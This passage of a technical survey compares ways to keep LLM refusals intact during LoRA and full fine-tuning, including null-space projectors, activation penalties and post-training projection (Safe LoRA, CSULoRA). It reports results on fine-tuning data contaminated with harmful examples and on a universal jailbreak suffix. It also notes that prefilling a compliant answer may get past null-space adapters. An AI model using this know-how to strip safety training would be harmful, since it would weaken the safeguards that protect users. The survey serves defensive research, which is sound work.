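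The constraint also helps when the training data contains harmful examples. In a layer that computes Wx + BAΠx, let n be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients are n(AΠx)ᵀ for B and Bᵀn(Πx)ᵀ for A, and both vanish when Πx = 0. So if a harmful training prompt resembles the collected ones, the adapter learns almost nothing from the prompt's tokens. It can still learn from the tokens of the harmful answer. An attacker who supplies the first words of a compliant answer might therefore be more likely to succeed than one who only asks, and evaluations of null-space adapters should test this case.

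### Where the guarantee breaks

A few hundred varied prompts are probably enough to make ΔW = 0 the only update that satisfies the exact constraint. At 20 tokens each, 520 prompts give X 10,400 columns, while the inputs to Llama-2-7B's query and value matrices have only 4,096 entries, so X almost certainly has full rank.

Counting eigenvalues below a threshold τ as zero frees some directions, with an error on the collected inputs of at most

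‖ΔWΠX‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × √τ

where the norm is the largest singular value. For X = diag(10, 0.1), the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 100 and 0.01, and a threshold of 0.1 frees the second direction. The example update becomes [[0, 1], [0, 2]], and its output on the weak input (0, 0.1) is (0.1, 0.2) instead of zero.

Small errors can grow through the model. If every layer adds an error of the same size and passes on earlier errors unchanged, the total after 32 layers is 32 times one layer's error. If each layer also magnifies the error it receives by 20%, the total is about 1,700 times one layer's error. Like SaLoRA's bound, this bound grows with ‖ΔW‖.

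The threshold removes protection from rare topics first. A direction that all 520 prompts share has an eigenvalue about 520 times as large as an equally strong direction that only one prompt uses. If only one prompt concerns fraud, the directions specific to fraud are among the first to lose protection. Eigenvalues also grow with the number of prompts, so a fixed τ frees fewer directions as the prompt set grows. Dividing XXᵀ by the number of tokens avoids this.

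The guarantee doesn't extend to new harmful prompts, which may only partly resemble the prompts used to compute the protected subspace. If 5% of a new input's squared length lies in the free subspace, the adapter receives a vector 22% as long as the original. Only an experiment can show whether this is enough to break a refusal.

LoRA adds a problem of its own, because optimising A and B separately produces a combined update that violates the constraint. *Janus-LoRA* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in image classifiers. For example, let A = (1, 1), let B start at zero, and let (1, 0) be a protected input. Projecting A's gradient keeps its first entry at 1. When B becomes (0.1, 0.2), the adapter adds (0.1, 0.2) to the layer's output for the protected input, even though A's gradient was projected correctly throughout.

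Chen and colleagues compute a safe update for the whole matrix, then use least squares to find the changes in A and B that come closest to it. This greatly reduced the constraint violation but can't eliminate it in general, because any change to B is still multiplied by an A whose output on protected inputs is nonzero. Placing a frozen Π to the right of A is simpler and enforces the constraint exactly for the chosen subspace.

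### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, the design by Zhang and colleagues that has a frozen projector on its input side, combines this constraint with a special starting point for the adapter:

1. Run 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench through the aligned model and compute C = XXᵀ for each layer.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of WC and multiply the result by C⁻¹. This recovers W as a sum of components, ordered by how much they contribute on harmful prompts.
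3. Use the 128 components that contribute least to initialise B and A.
4. Build the projector P from a second set of 520 prompts, keeping the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.
5. Freeze W′ = W − BAP, so that the model initially behaves as before, and train B and A with the layer computing W′x + BAPx.

The description leaves some gaps for anyone reproducing the method. Step 2 inverts C, which requires C to have no zero eigenvalues, but P in step 4 would then be zero. Zhang and colleagues make C invertible by adding a small amount to its diagonal. They give no tolerance for treating small eigenvalues as zero in step 4, but they must have used one, or collected fewer inputs than the estimate above. An exact null space would shrink to nothing as they added prompts, yet accuracy stayed stable. The second prompt set is also unclear. They call it RealToxicityPrompts, which is a collection of sentence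 openings, but their citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 mathematics examples with p = 0.1. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy, both in per cent.

| Start of the adapter | No projector | Null-space projector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 56.0 / 23.8 (plain LoRA) | 5.2 / 26.2 |
| Components that matter least on harmful prompts | 52.0 / 28.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 |

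The projector provides nearly all the protection. The starting point lowers the harmful score by 1.6 points with the projector and by 4 points without it. This makes sense because initialisation doesn't constrain later updates, so an adapter can still add an update that overrides the safety-relevant components of W, even when those components are frozen.

The projector lowers accuracy only slightly, from 28.6% to 28.0% with the same starting point. This comparison is more reliable than the one with plain LoRA, because LoRA had rank 8 while GuardSpace trained 128 components, or 16 times as many parameters. The larger adapter may explain much of GuardSpace's lead in accuracy over plain LoRA, including the 26.2% it reached from a zero start.

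The protection also held as contamination increased:

| Harmful score (%) by contamination ratio | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The untouched model scored 2.4%. We would expect a flat row from the gradient argument, since an adapter that can't respond to harmful prompts can't learn much from extra ones. AsFT's penalty only discourages such learning, and the scores in its row rise.

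Results on other models were similar. On the same mathematics task, the harmful score fell from 30.0% with plain LoRA to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and from 50.0% to 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Accuracy on Qwen was within one percentage point of plain LoRA's. The Gemma results are less useful for judging how well the methods learn the task, because every method left the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, when it already solved 77.2% of the problems.

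Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of prompts used to build the projector. With 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%, and above about 220 it settled between 4% and 6%. They conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough. That may hold for broad benchmarks of harmful requests, but if the sample missed a narrow topic, failures on that topic would hardly change the average score. In a separate test, they tracked attack success over eight epochs with and without the projector. Without it, attack success rose above 20% only after six or seven epochs, so a short trial run would have made the two versions look equally safe.

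GuardSpace has the best results of any constraint covered so far, but they come from a single group and no independent test has yet supported them. SaLoRA's early results also looked strong until other groups tested it on contaminated data.

### Coupled weight and activation constraints

Peng and colleagues' method, CWAC, combines a null-space projection with a penalty on activations. They test it using full fine-tuning, which doesn't have LoRA's rank limit.

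In each intermediate layer, the weight half projects the gradient of only one matrix, which writes the feed-forward block's output into the model's main stream of activations. The reasons for choosing this matrix are that all of the block's calculations pass through it and that its wide input (11,008 entries in Llama-2-7B) leaves more free directions. All other matrices train without projection. The induction argument therefore doesn't apply, because the attention matrices can change the protected matrices' inputs.

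The activation half is meant to cover this gap. Peng and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector with a few active features from a much larger set. The training data is about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. They pick the 100 features most closely tied to safety and record their values on held-out harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, each batch also includes harmful prompts, and the loss includes 0.5 times the mean squared change in those features.

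They trained four models on 5,000 harmless examples from each of three tasks: sentiment, news classification and mathematics. The table gives harmful scores as percentages, averaged over the tasks. Two of the averages printed in the paper don't match its scores for the individual tasks, so these are recalculated from those scores.

| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
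|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The projection alone removes most of the damage on every model. Adding the activation penalty lowers the score by another 6 to 7 points on Llama-3 and Gemma and by less than 2 on Llama-2, but raises it by nearly 5 on Mistral. Peng and colleagues conclude that combining the two is necessary, although on Mistral the projection alone did better on all three tasks.

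The smaller differences may also be noise. On sentiment classification, the full method scored 9.9% on Llama-2 in the main experiment and 15.8% in the ablation, so results from two apparently identical set-ups can differ by about 6 points.

The accuracy figures raise more doubts. Adding the activation penalty to the projection increased average task accuracy by 4 to 5 points on every model, which is odd because the penalty is a second restriction on training. Llama-2-7B also reached about 70% on mathematics, compared with 28% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Full fine-tuning on more examples should improve accuracy, but not by that much.

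With CWAC, which leaves some matrices unconstrained, the harmful score rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to 10⁻⁴. Without any constraint, it rose from 53% to 80%. An exact projection on every matrix would hold at any learning rate, so the rise under CWAC could come from the unprojected matrices or from the optimiser. The training procedure projects only the gradients, and AdamW can undo the projection.

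Contaminated data had a smaller effect, which depended on the model. On sentiment classification with Llama-2, CWAC's harmful score rose from 10.5% at p = 0.05 to 30.8% at p = 0.5, while the score for unconstrained training ranged from 73% to 82%. On mathematics with Llama-3, CWAC's score rose only from 7.8% at p = 0.05 to 10.0% at p = 0.2.

Preparing the projection takes only about 18 minutes on one GPU. The autoencoder takes another 6.5 hours per model, which is a lot for a gain of a few points on some models. A developer could start with the projection, extend it to every trained matrix, and add the activation penalty only if harmful scores remain too high.

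### SafeAnchor over a sequence of domains

Most experiments in this field fine-tune a model once. But a company may adapt the same model to medicine, then to law, then to code, and small losses of safety can add up. SafeAnchor addresses this repeated fine-tuning by suppressing the part of each task gradient that lies along protected directions in the space of adapter parameters.

Guo, Wu and Yiu join all the entries of a layer's B and A into one long vector and compute a Fisher information matrix for it, like the one in AlignGuard-LoRA. They use 500 safety examples instead of the new task's data, which avoids AlignGuard-LoRA's main weakness. The safety subspace consists of the leading eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues make up 90% of the total. About eight directions were enough for each query matrix, whose adapter has 131,072 parameters, so the constraint leaves almost the whole adapter free.

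The 500 examples also include harmless questions with helpful answers, so the small number of directions doesn't show that refusals alone are low-dimensional.

Training in each domain then works as follows:

- Remove the safety component from the task gradient. In layers where the Fisher matrix is small, remove only part of it.
- Add a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the safety examples, compared with the model before this domain.
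- After the domain, measure the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts. If it has fallen below 95% of the original rate, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and domain data.
- Recompute the safety directions on the new model and merge them with the old ones.

For a reimplementation, it matters a lot whether A stays the same between domains. The update is BA, so a direction in B corresponds to a fixed change in the weights only if A doesn't change. The published algorithm initialises new adapter parameters for each domain. With a new random A, the old protected directions in B would correspond to different weight changes and would protect very little. Guo, Wu and Yiu report a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 between the safety directions of successive stages, which suggests that their code carried A over or reused the same random values.

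Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 5,000 harmless examples per domain. The safety score averages the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
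| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Plain LoRA loses more with each of the first three domains (13, 17 and 18 points), then less as there is less left to lose. SafeAnchor loses about 2 points per domain, with no sign of levelling off. If this continued, it would lose about 20 points over ten domains. SafeAnchor greatly slows the loss but doesn't stop it, so a developer still has to test the model after each domain.

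After training on three domains, SafeAnchor scored 61.4 on domain performance, compared with 62.7 for plain LoRA and 38.2 before any training. Results were similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with plain LoRA. The order of the domains had little effect, as SafeAnchor's final safety score stayed between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders of medicine, law and code.

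In the ablation, most of the benefit came from the projection. A strict projection raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 79.6. Allowing some of the safety component through in less sensitive layers raised it to 82.4, which is surprising because a looser constraint should protect less. The output penalty added 1.3 points, and monitoring with replay added another 1.5. When Guo, Wu and Yiu computed the safety directions once and never updated them, the complete method's score dropped from 85.2 to 80.1. This supports Springer and colleagues' concern that sensitive directions move as the weights change, although they moved slowly enough here that one update per domain was sufficient.

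The replay figures seem slightly inconsistent. The replay threshold is 95% of 91.4, or 86.8, yet the average score after three domains is 85.2. Two of the five runs triggered replay after the code domain and recovered to about 89. If the monitor and the results table use the same score, the other three runs must have averaged about 82.7, low enough to trigger replay too. They may use different scores, since the method describes the monitor as a refusal rate and 91.4 is the composite. The composite also looks high. To average 91.4 across three components with a maximum of 100, a model must score at least 74 on each, including a truthfulness test on which 7-billion-parameter models of that generation usually did much worse.

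The baseline with 10% safety data also did worse than one might expect, since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. None of the domain data was harmful, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a fine-tuning service that accepts contaminated data. Eight protected directions per matrix might not be enough when training examples push the model directly towards compliance, since SaLoRA's 32 were not enough in that case.

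### The reverse constraint

The same projection can protect general ability from safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general-purpose data, covering abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness, and suppress the part of each safety gradient that lies in the span of those gradients. They refresh these directions periodically, and claim only that small steps preserve the reference losses to first order. Across supervised and preference training, their method (OGPSA) raised the average gain over safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reaches a similar result with plain LoRA and no projection. Training on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with refusals cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B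 from 40.1% to 7.8% on one benchmark, while accuracy on mathematics went from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full fine-tuning on the same data almost eliminated successful attacks but lowered mathematics accuracy to 60.4%. These experiments show that a model can learn new refusals in directions that its other abilities barely use. The refusals already in a released chat model may not be equally separate, because its developer probably trained them with full fine-tuning and no such constraint. However, a developer who adds safety training as an adapter keeps the B matrix that O-LoRA needs to protect that training later.

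## Comparing training-time constraints with one projection after training

A developer can also train the adapter without constraints and correct it once afterward. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) is the usual baseline for this approach. It keeps the part of an update that lies inside V's column space and suppresses the rest. AsFT, the training penalty built on V, also favors updates inside that space, while SaLoRA keeps updates out of the subspace it protects.

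### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

1. Fine-tune the aligned model with plain LoRA.
2. For each adapted matrix, compute V and build C from it, by default with the shortcut VVᵀ/‖V‖.
3. Compute CΔW and its cosine similarity with ΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

One can also choose a number K and project the K updates with the lowest similarity instead of setting a threshold. Hsu and colleagues don't project every update by default because the adapter also holds what the model learned about the task.

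If C is a true projector P, the similarity equals ‖PΔW‖/‖ΔW‖, and its square is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside the subspace V. For ΔW = [[3, 1], [4, 2]] and P = diag(1, 0), that share is 10/30, so the similarity is 0.58. At τ = 0.35, the value used on dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA would leave this update unchanged even though two thirds of its squared length lies outside V. It would project the update only if the share inside V were below 0.35², or about 12%, and would then remove everything outside V. A small difference in the share near this threshold therefore determines whether an update stays intact or loses about 88% of its squared length.

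With the shortcut, the similarity also depends on how uneven V's singular values are. If V were square with equal singular values, VVᵀ would be a multiple of the identity, so every update would have a similarity of 1 and Safe LoRA would never project anything. Scaling V changes CΔW but not the similarity. A small V therefore doesn't affect which updates the method selects for projection, but it can shrink the selected ones almost to zero.

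A threshold chosen for one model may therefore have a quite different effect on another. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried τ = 0.35 on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B and found that it projected very few updates and hardly differed from plain LoRA. They used 0.5 instead, the default in the released code.

### What one projection achieved

Each cell below gives the value before and after projection. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. The task score is a general ability grade out of 10 for the harmful-only data, and ROUGE-1 F1 for the summarization data, which included 100 harmful examples.

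| Model and data | Share of updates projected | Harmfulness | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | All | 4.66 → 1.055 | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | About 11% | 2.63 → 1.297 | 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful only | All | 4.637 → 1.10 | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries | About 35% | 1.65 → 1.268 | 49.37% → 49.04% |

The best-known result, a fall in harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.055, is the least informative because deleting the adapter would have done as well. The summarization experiment is a better test. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues projected seven updates, or 11% of the 64 query and value matrices. The model kept about 95% of its improvement in ROUGE, and its harmfulness fell to 1.297, close to the 1.27 that plain LoRA produced on clean summaries, so the projection removed nearly all of the added harmfulness from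 the harmful examples.

Llama-3 needed more projection, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker safety training. They think this makes V a less effective guide. Llama-3 also lost more performance on clean data, where projection lowered ROUGE from 49.04% to 47.64% and harmfulness only from 1.16 to 1.15. On Gemma, Safe LoRA reduced harmfulness from 3.803 to 2.209, still far above the original 1.033, and the model lost about a fifth of its improvement on the task.

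The number of projected adapter updates rose with contamination, from 7 at 10% harmful data to 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. Harmfulness after projection stayed between 1.23 and 1.31, compared with 3.915 for plain LoRA at the highest ratio. The paper doesn't give the thresholds for these runs, so it is unclear whether one fixed threshold produced all three counts. If it did, the result is impressive. But if the counts were chosen using the known contamination ratio, a fine-tuning service couldn't do the same, because it doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful.

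The 10% run also suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Its harmfulness grade without projection was 1.533, compared with 2.63 in the main experiment, which had almost the same contamination. Unless the set-ups differed in some undescribed way, grades from similar fine-tuning runs can differ by about one point on a five-point scale.

### Why the order matters

Projecting afterwards and training under a constraint can give different adapters even with the same subspace. Suppose a model has two trainable weights, w, starting at (0, 0), and the task loss is

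L(w) = ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*), with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and w\* = (1, 1).

Only changes along the first axis are allowed. Plain training ends at (1, 1), and projecting that result gives (1, 0), where the loss is ½ × 2 = 1. Training under the constraint minimises the loss over points of the form (x, 0). With u = x − 1, the loss is u² − u + 1, which is smallest at u = 0.5. The constrained optimum is (1.5, 0), with a loss of 0.75. The first weight moves further than in plain training, which offsets some of the loss caused by holding the second weight at zero.

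The difference comes from the off-diagonal entry of H, which measures how much the best value of one weight depends on the other.

| Off-diagonal entry of H | Loss before training | Projected afterwards | Trained under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 |

With an entry of zero, constraining the update during training and projecting it afterward give the same result. In the last row, projection leaves the model worse at the task than it was before fine-tuning. Constrained training can't make the model worse than it started if it reaches its optimum, because leaving the weights unchanged always satisfies the constraint.

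If the suppressed part of the update has size t, the gap between the two losses is H₁₂²t²/(2H₁₁), where H₁₂ is the off-diagonal entry and H₁₁ is the top-left one. The gap grows with the square of t, so projecting after training gives nearly the same loss as constraining during training when plain LoRA has put only a small part of the update in the suppressed directions.

The same dependence can exist between matrices. If Safe LoRA projects seven of 64 updates, it leaves the other 57 unchanged, even though they were trained to work with the original seven. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that projecting only some layers disrupts the consistency of the model's learned features.

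However, the example concerns only the training loss, and contaminated training data includes harmful answers. An optimiser that makes up for blocked directions does so for the harmful examples too. If L were the loss on those examples, training under the constraint would fit them better than projection does. We should therefore expect training-time constraints to do better on the task than projection, but to be safer only if the model can't learn to comply with harmful requests through the directions left free.

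A compromise is to project and then train a little more under the constraint. At (1, 0) in the first example, the gradient is (−1, −2). Keeping only its first entry and taking one step of size 0.5 reaches (1.5, 0). A real model would need more than one step, but probably far fewer than a full run takes. None of the comparisons below includes this option.

### AsFT and Safe LoRA

Comparing AsFT with Safe LoRA comes closest to isolating the effect of applying the constraint during training rather than after it, since both use the same matrix C. But AsFT penalises the part of the update outside V in every adapted matrix, whereas Safe LoRA replaces only the updates that fall below its threshold.

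Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 news classification examples at five contamination ratios. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy, both in per cent.

| Contamination ratio | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 / 82.9 | 1.6 / 83.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 / 78.6 | 2.0 / 84.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| 0.15 | 4.2 / 82.2 | 6.8 / 84.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 / 80.0 | 6.0 / 82.8 |
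| Average | 6.76 / 80.98 | 4.08 / 83.78 |

The difference in average safety comes entirely from the p = 0.2 row. Without that row, the harmful scores average 3.45% for Safe LoRA and 3.60% for AsFT, while AsFT still has higher accuracy (84.0% versus 81.2%). These results roughly match the prediction from the quadratic example.

In the first row, Safe LoRA's results are identical to plain LoRA's, which suggests that no update fell below the threshold. If so, Safe LoRA correctly left a clean adapter unchanged, and the projection reduced accuracy only when the data contained harmful examples.

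AsFT has a clearer safety advantage in other experiments. With p fixed at 0.1, Yang and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 500 to 2,500. Safe LoRA's harmful score rose from 2.8% to 8.8%, while AsFT's stayed between 1.6% and 4.0%. Together with the p = 0.2 result, this suggests that one projection becomes less effective as the number of harmful examples grows. AsFT was also more accurate in all nine combinations of sample size and contamination, though by only 0.1 points on clean data.

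The next table covers other tasks and models at p = 0.1. The last column is the difference in harmful scores divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary with the choice of test prompts. If this value is below about 2, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Setting | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 0.8 |
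| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, general instructions | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 26.4 / 87.8 | 15.2 / 92.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, news | 8.4 / 85.5 | 5.2 / 87.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, news | 8.4 / 84.7 | 6.0 / 86.6 | 1.0 |

These standard errors assume 250 test prompts. Yang and colleagues don't state the number, but nearly all their harmful scores are multiples of 0.4%, which is one prompt in 250. (Safe LoRA's 4.2% at p = 0.15 is an exception, and may be a misprint.) The standard error of a score s from n prompts is √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 1.5 points for 5.6% and 1.2 points for 4.0%. The standard error of their difference is √(1.5² + 1.2²), or about 1.9 points. The scores 5.6% and 4.0% correspond to 14 and 10 unsafe answers, and this difference is too small to be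 meaningful by itself.

AsFT's advantage on mathematics and on Llama-3 is too large to be due to the choice of prompts. All seven differences favour AsFT, which is stronger evidence than any of the four small ones alone. But the standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which may be large. AsFT's two conflicting harmful scores on mathematics, noted earlier, differ by as much as the two methods do on Llama-3. Both scores are far below Safe LoRA's 36.0%, but AsFT's lead in accuracy on mathematics is less certain because its accuracy figures also conflict.

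### Whether the comparison is fair

Each method has a setting that trades safety against accuracy, λ for AsFT and the threshold τ for Safe LoRA. Comparing one setting of each can mislead, since a stricter threshold might have brought Safe LoRA's harmful score on mathematics well below 36.0%. Yang and colleagues report a single Safe LoRA result per experiment and don't state the threshold, so it's unclear whether they tuned it for each task or model, or at all.

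A fairer test compares harmful scores at settings with about the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues published AsFT results for several values of λ, so AsFT's setting can be chosen to roughly match Safe LoRA's accuracy. On news classification, AsFT at λ = 10 had 81.9% accuracy and a harmful score of 1.2%, while Safe LoRA had 81.2% and 5.6%. On sentiment classification, AsFT at λ = 100 had 89.5% accuracy and a harmful score of 1.2%, while Safe LoRA had 89.2% and 11.2%.

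AsFT looks better when matched in this way than in the AsFT paper's comparison, where most of its advantage on these tasks is in accuracy. Safe LoRA might do as well with a better threshold. However, Hsu and colleagues varied τ on the summaries and found that projecting more updates tended to lower utility more, so a stricter threshold would probably have lowered the accuracy as well as the harmful score.

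AsFT's advantage also doesn't show that V is a good guide. If AsFT acts mostly as weight decay, as the earlier calculations suggest, these experiments compare keeping every update small during training with projecting a few of them after training.

Yang and colleagues also tested both methods with harmful examples from four collections, at p = 0.1. The average harmful score was 7.6% for Safe LoRA and 5.6% for AsFT. These averages were recalculated from the individual scores because the printed average for AsFT (6.7%) doesn't match them. The same collections were harder for both methods, and BeaverTails was the hardest, at 18.8% for Safe LoRA and 14.4% for AsFT. The source of the harmful data therefore had more effect than the choice between these methods.

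### SaLoRA and Safe LoRA

Li and colleagues compared SaLoRA with Safe LoRA after training four models on the harmless Alpaca data. Each cell gives the harmful score in per cent at rank 16, then at rank 32.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
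| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

SaLoRA has the lower score in all eight comparisons. With about 150 test prompts, the rank-16 difference is 3.7 standard errors on Llama-2-7B and 2.1 on Llama-3.1, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Llama-3.1 was also attacked with a universal jailbreak suffix, a string of 128 tokens optimised on Llama-2 and Vicuna and added to every harmful prompt. SaLoRA stayed about as safe as the original model and clearly beat Safe LoRA.

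The comparison still favours SaLoRA because its test prompts and the prompts used to build SaLoRA's safety subspace both come from AdvBench, so they share a style and cover similar topics. Safe LoRA uses no prompts, so it couldn't benefit from this similarity. Testing on a different collection of harmful requests would show how much of SaLoRA's lead depends on it.

Safe LoRA may also have performed worse in this comparison than it could have. Li and colleagues call it unstable because its performance depends on its hyperparameters, but they report only one result per model and rank, and their main text doesn't state a threshold. In the original experiments, Safe LoRA almost completely restored the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Alpaca, lowering harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09 and the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 87% to 7%. In Li and colleagues' test at rank 32,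 it undid only about half of the damage. They also used four times the learning rate and at least twice the adapter rank of the original experiments, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference.

The SaLoRA paper also gives no utility figure for Safe LoRA in its commonsense experiment. Its results therefore show that SaLoRA was safer than the paper's version of Safe LoRA, but not which method offered the better trade-off between safety and utility.

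Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured both safety and utility in the experiment with 5% harmful data described earlier. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts answered without a refusal phrase, then the percentage score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Acts | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 2.69 / 73.57 | 2.50 / 76.50 |
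| Plain LoRA | – | 60.58 / 82.96 | 48.85 / 84.42 |
| SaLoRA | During training | 40.58 / 81.59 | 54.62 / 85.00 |
| Safe LoRA | After training | 62.12 / 80.89 | 4.04 / 85.06 |
| CSULoRA | After training | 1.73 / 79.20 | 1.35 / 85.78 |

SaLoRA and Safe LoRA differ by less than a point in utility on either model, but which one is safer depends on the model. Both differences in safety are far too large to be sampling error if the test used 520 prompts, as the percentages imply. SaLoRA was at a disadvantage because it received only 64 safety samples instead of about 300. Even so, the results don't support a general rule that constraining updates during training is safer than projecting them afterward.

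Applying Safe LoRA after training with SaLoRA can undo SaLoRA's protection, because Safe LoRA projects the update onto directions that may overlap with those SaLoRA protects. Suppose SaLoRA protects the output direction (1, 0), and the trained adapter adds (0, 4) on some input. If V's main direction is (1, 1), projecting onto it turns (0, 4) into (2, 2), which has a component of 2 along the protected direction and so breaks SaLoRA's guarantee. SaLoRA combines better with defences that don't change the weights. When Li and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt to answer responsibly, the harmful score on Mistral at rank 32 fell from 36.5% to 10.7%.

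### A softer correction after training

CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has the best safety results in the table, and it also acts only after training. As described earlier, it splits each update into four blocks, keeps the one that lies inside V's main directions on both the input and output sides, and shrinks the others. Its corrected update minimises

½‖ΔW − ΔW₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖ΔW_b‖²

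where ΔW₀ is the trained update and the sum runs over the three blocks that lie partly or wholly outside V's main directions. The first term keeps the result close to the original adapter, and the second penalises the suspect blocks. Setting the derivative to zero gives each of those blocks a factor of 1/(1 + λ_b), so no further training is necessary.

The corrected update can have rank up to 2r because CSULoRA scales the parts inside and outside V's output directions differently, and each part can have rank up to r. The method then takes the best rank-r approximation so that the result fits the original adapter. This step can discard a little more of the update, including some of the block that was meant to stay intact.

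On Llama, CSULoRA kept 60% of plain LoRA's improvement on IFEval, compared with 78% for Safe LoRA. On Gemma, CSULoRA scored higher than plain LoRA. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against CSULoRA than against the untouched models, but on Llama they succeeded in 9 of 520 answers, compared with 14 for the untouched model, and that difference could be chance.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues credit the soft correction, which they contrast with hard projection. I think coverage is at least as likely an explanation, because CSULoRA corrects every adapted matrix, while Safe LoRA corrects only those below its threshold. On Llama, attack success was no lower with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA, which could mean that Safe LoRA changed too few matrices to make a difference. Running Safe LoRA with the threshold set to 1, so that it projects every matrix, would help separate the two explanations.

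The correction can also remove most of an update. Suppose V's main directions make up 10% of the directions on each side and the update is random. The fully aligned block then holds 1% of the squared length, the two mixed blocks hold 9% each and the outside block holds 81%. CSULoRA's formula multiplies the mixed blocks by 0.4 and the outside block by 0.07, which leaves about 4% of the squared length. A hard projection on the output side alone would leave 10%. If the main directions make up half of each side, CSULoRA's formula leaves 47% and the hard projection leaves 50%.

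The evidence comes from one training run per model and a refusal test that only looks for certain phrases. The test appears to count any answer containing "AI model" or "language model" as a refusal, even if the model goes on to comply. A judge that reads the whole answer could raise all the scores, but it is unlikely to close a gap of 60 points. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues didn't test AsFT or a null-space adapter, so there is still no direct comparison between the best correction after training and the strongest constraints during training.

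### The same question in safety training

The July 2025 version of *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* also compares intervening during training with intervening afterward, but its goal is to protect a model's reasoning from safety training. It starts with models already trained to reason, then adds safety training. Both interventions aim to suppress the part of the safety update that overlaps with the directions of the original weights.

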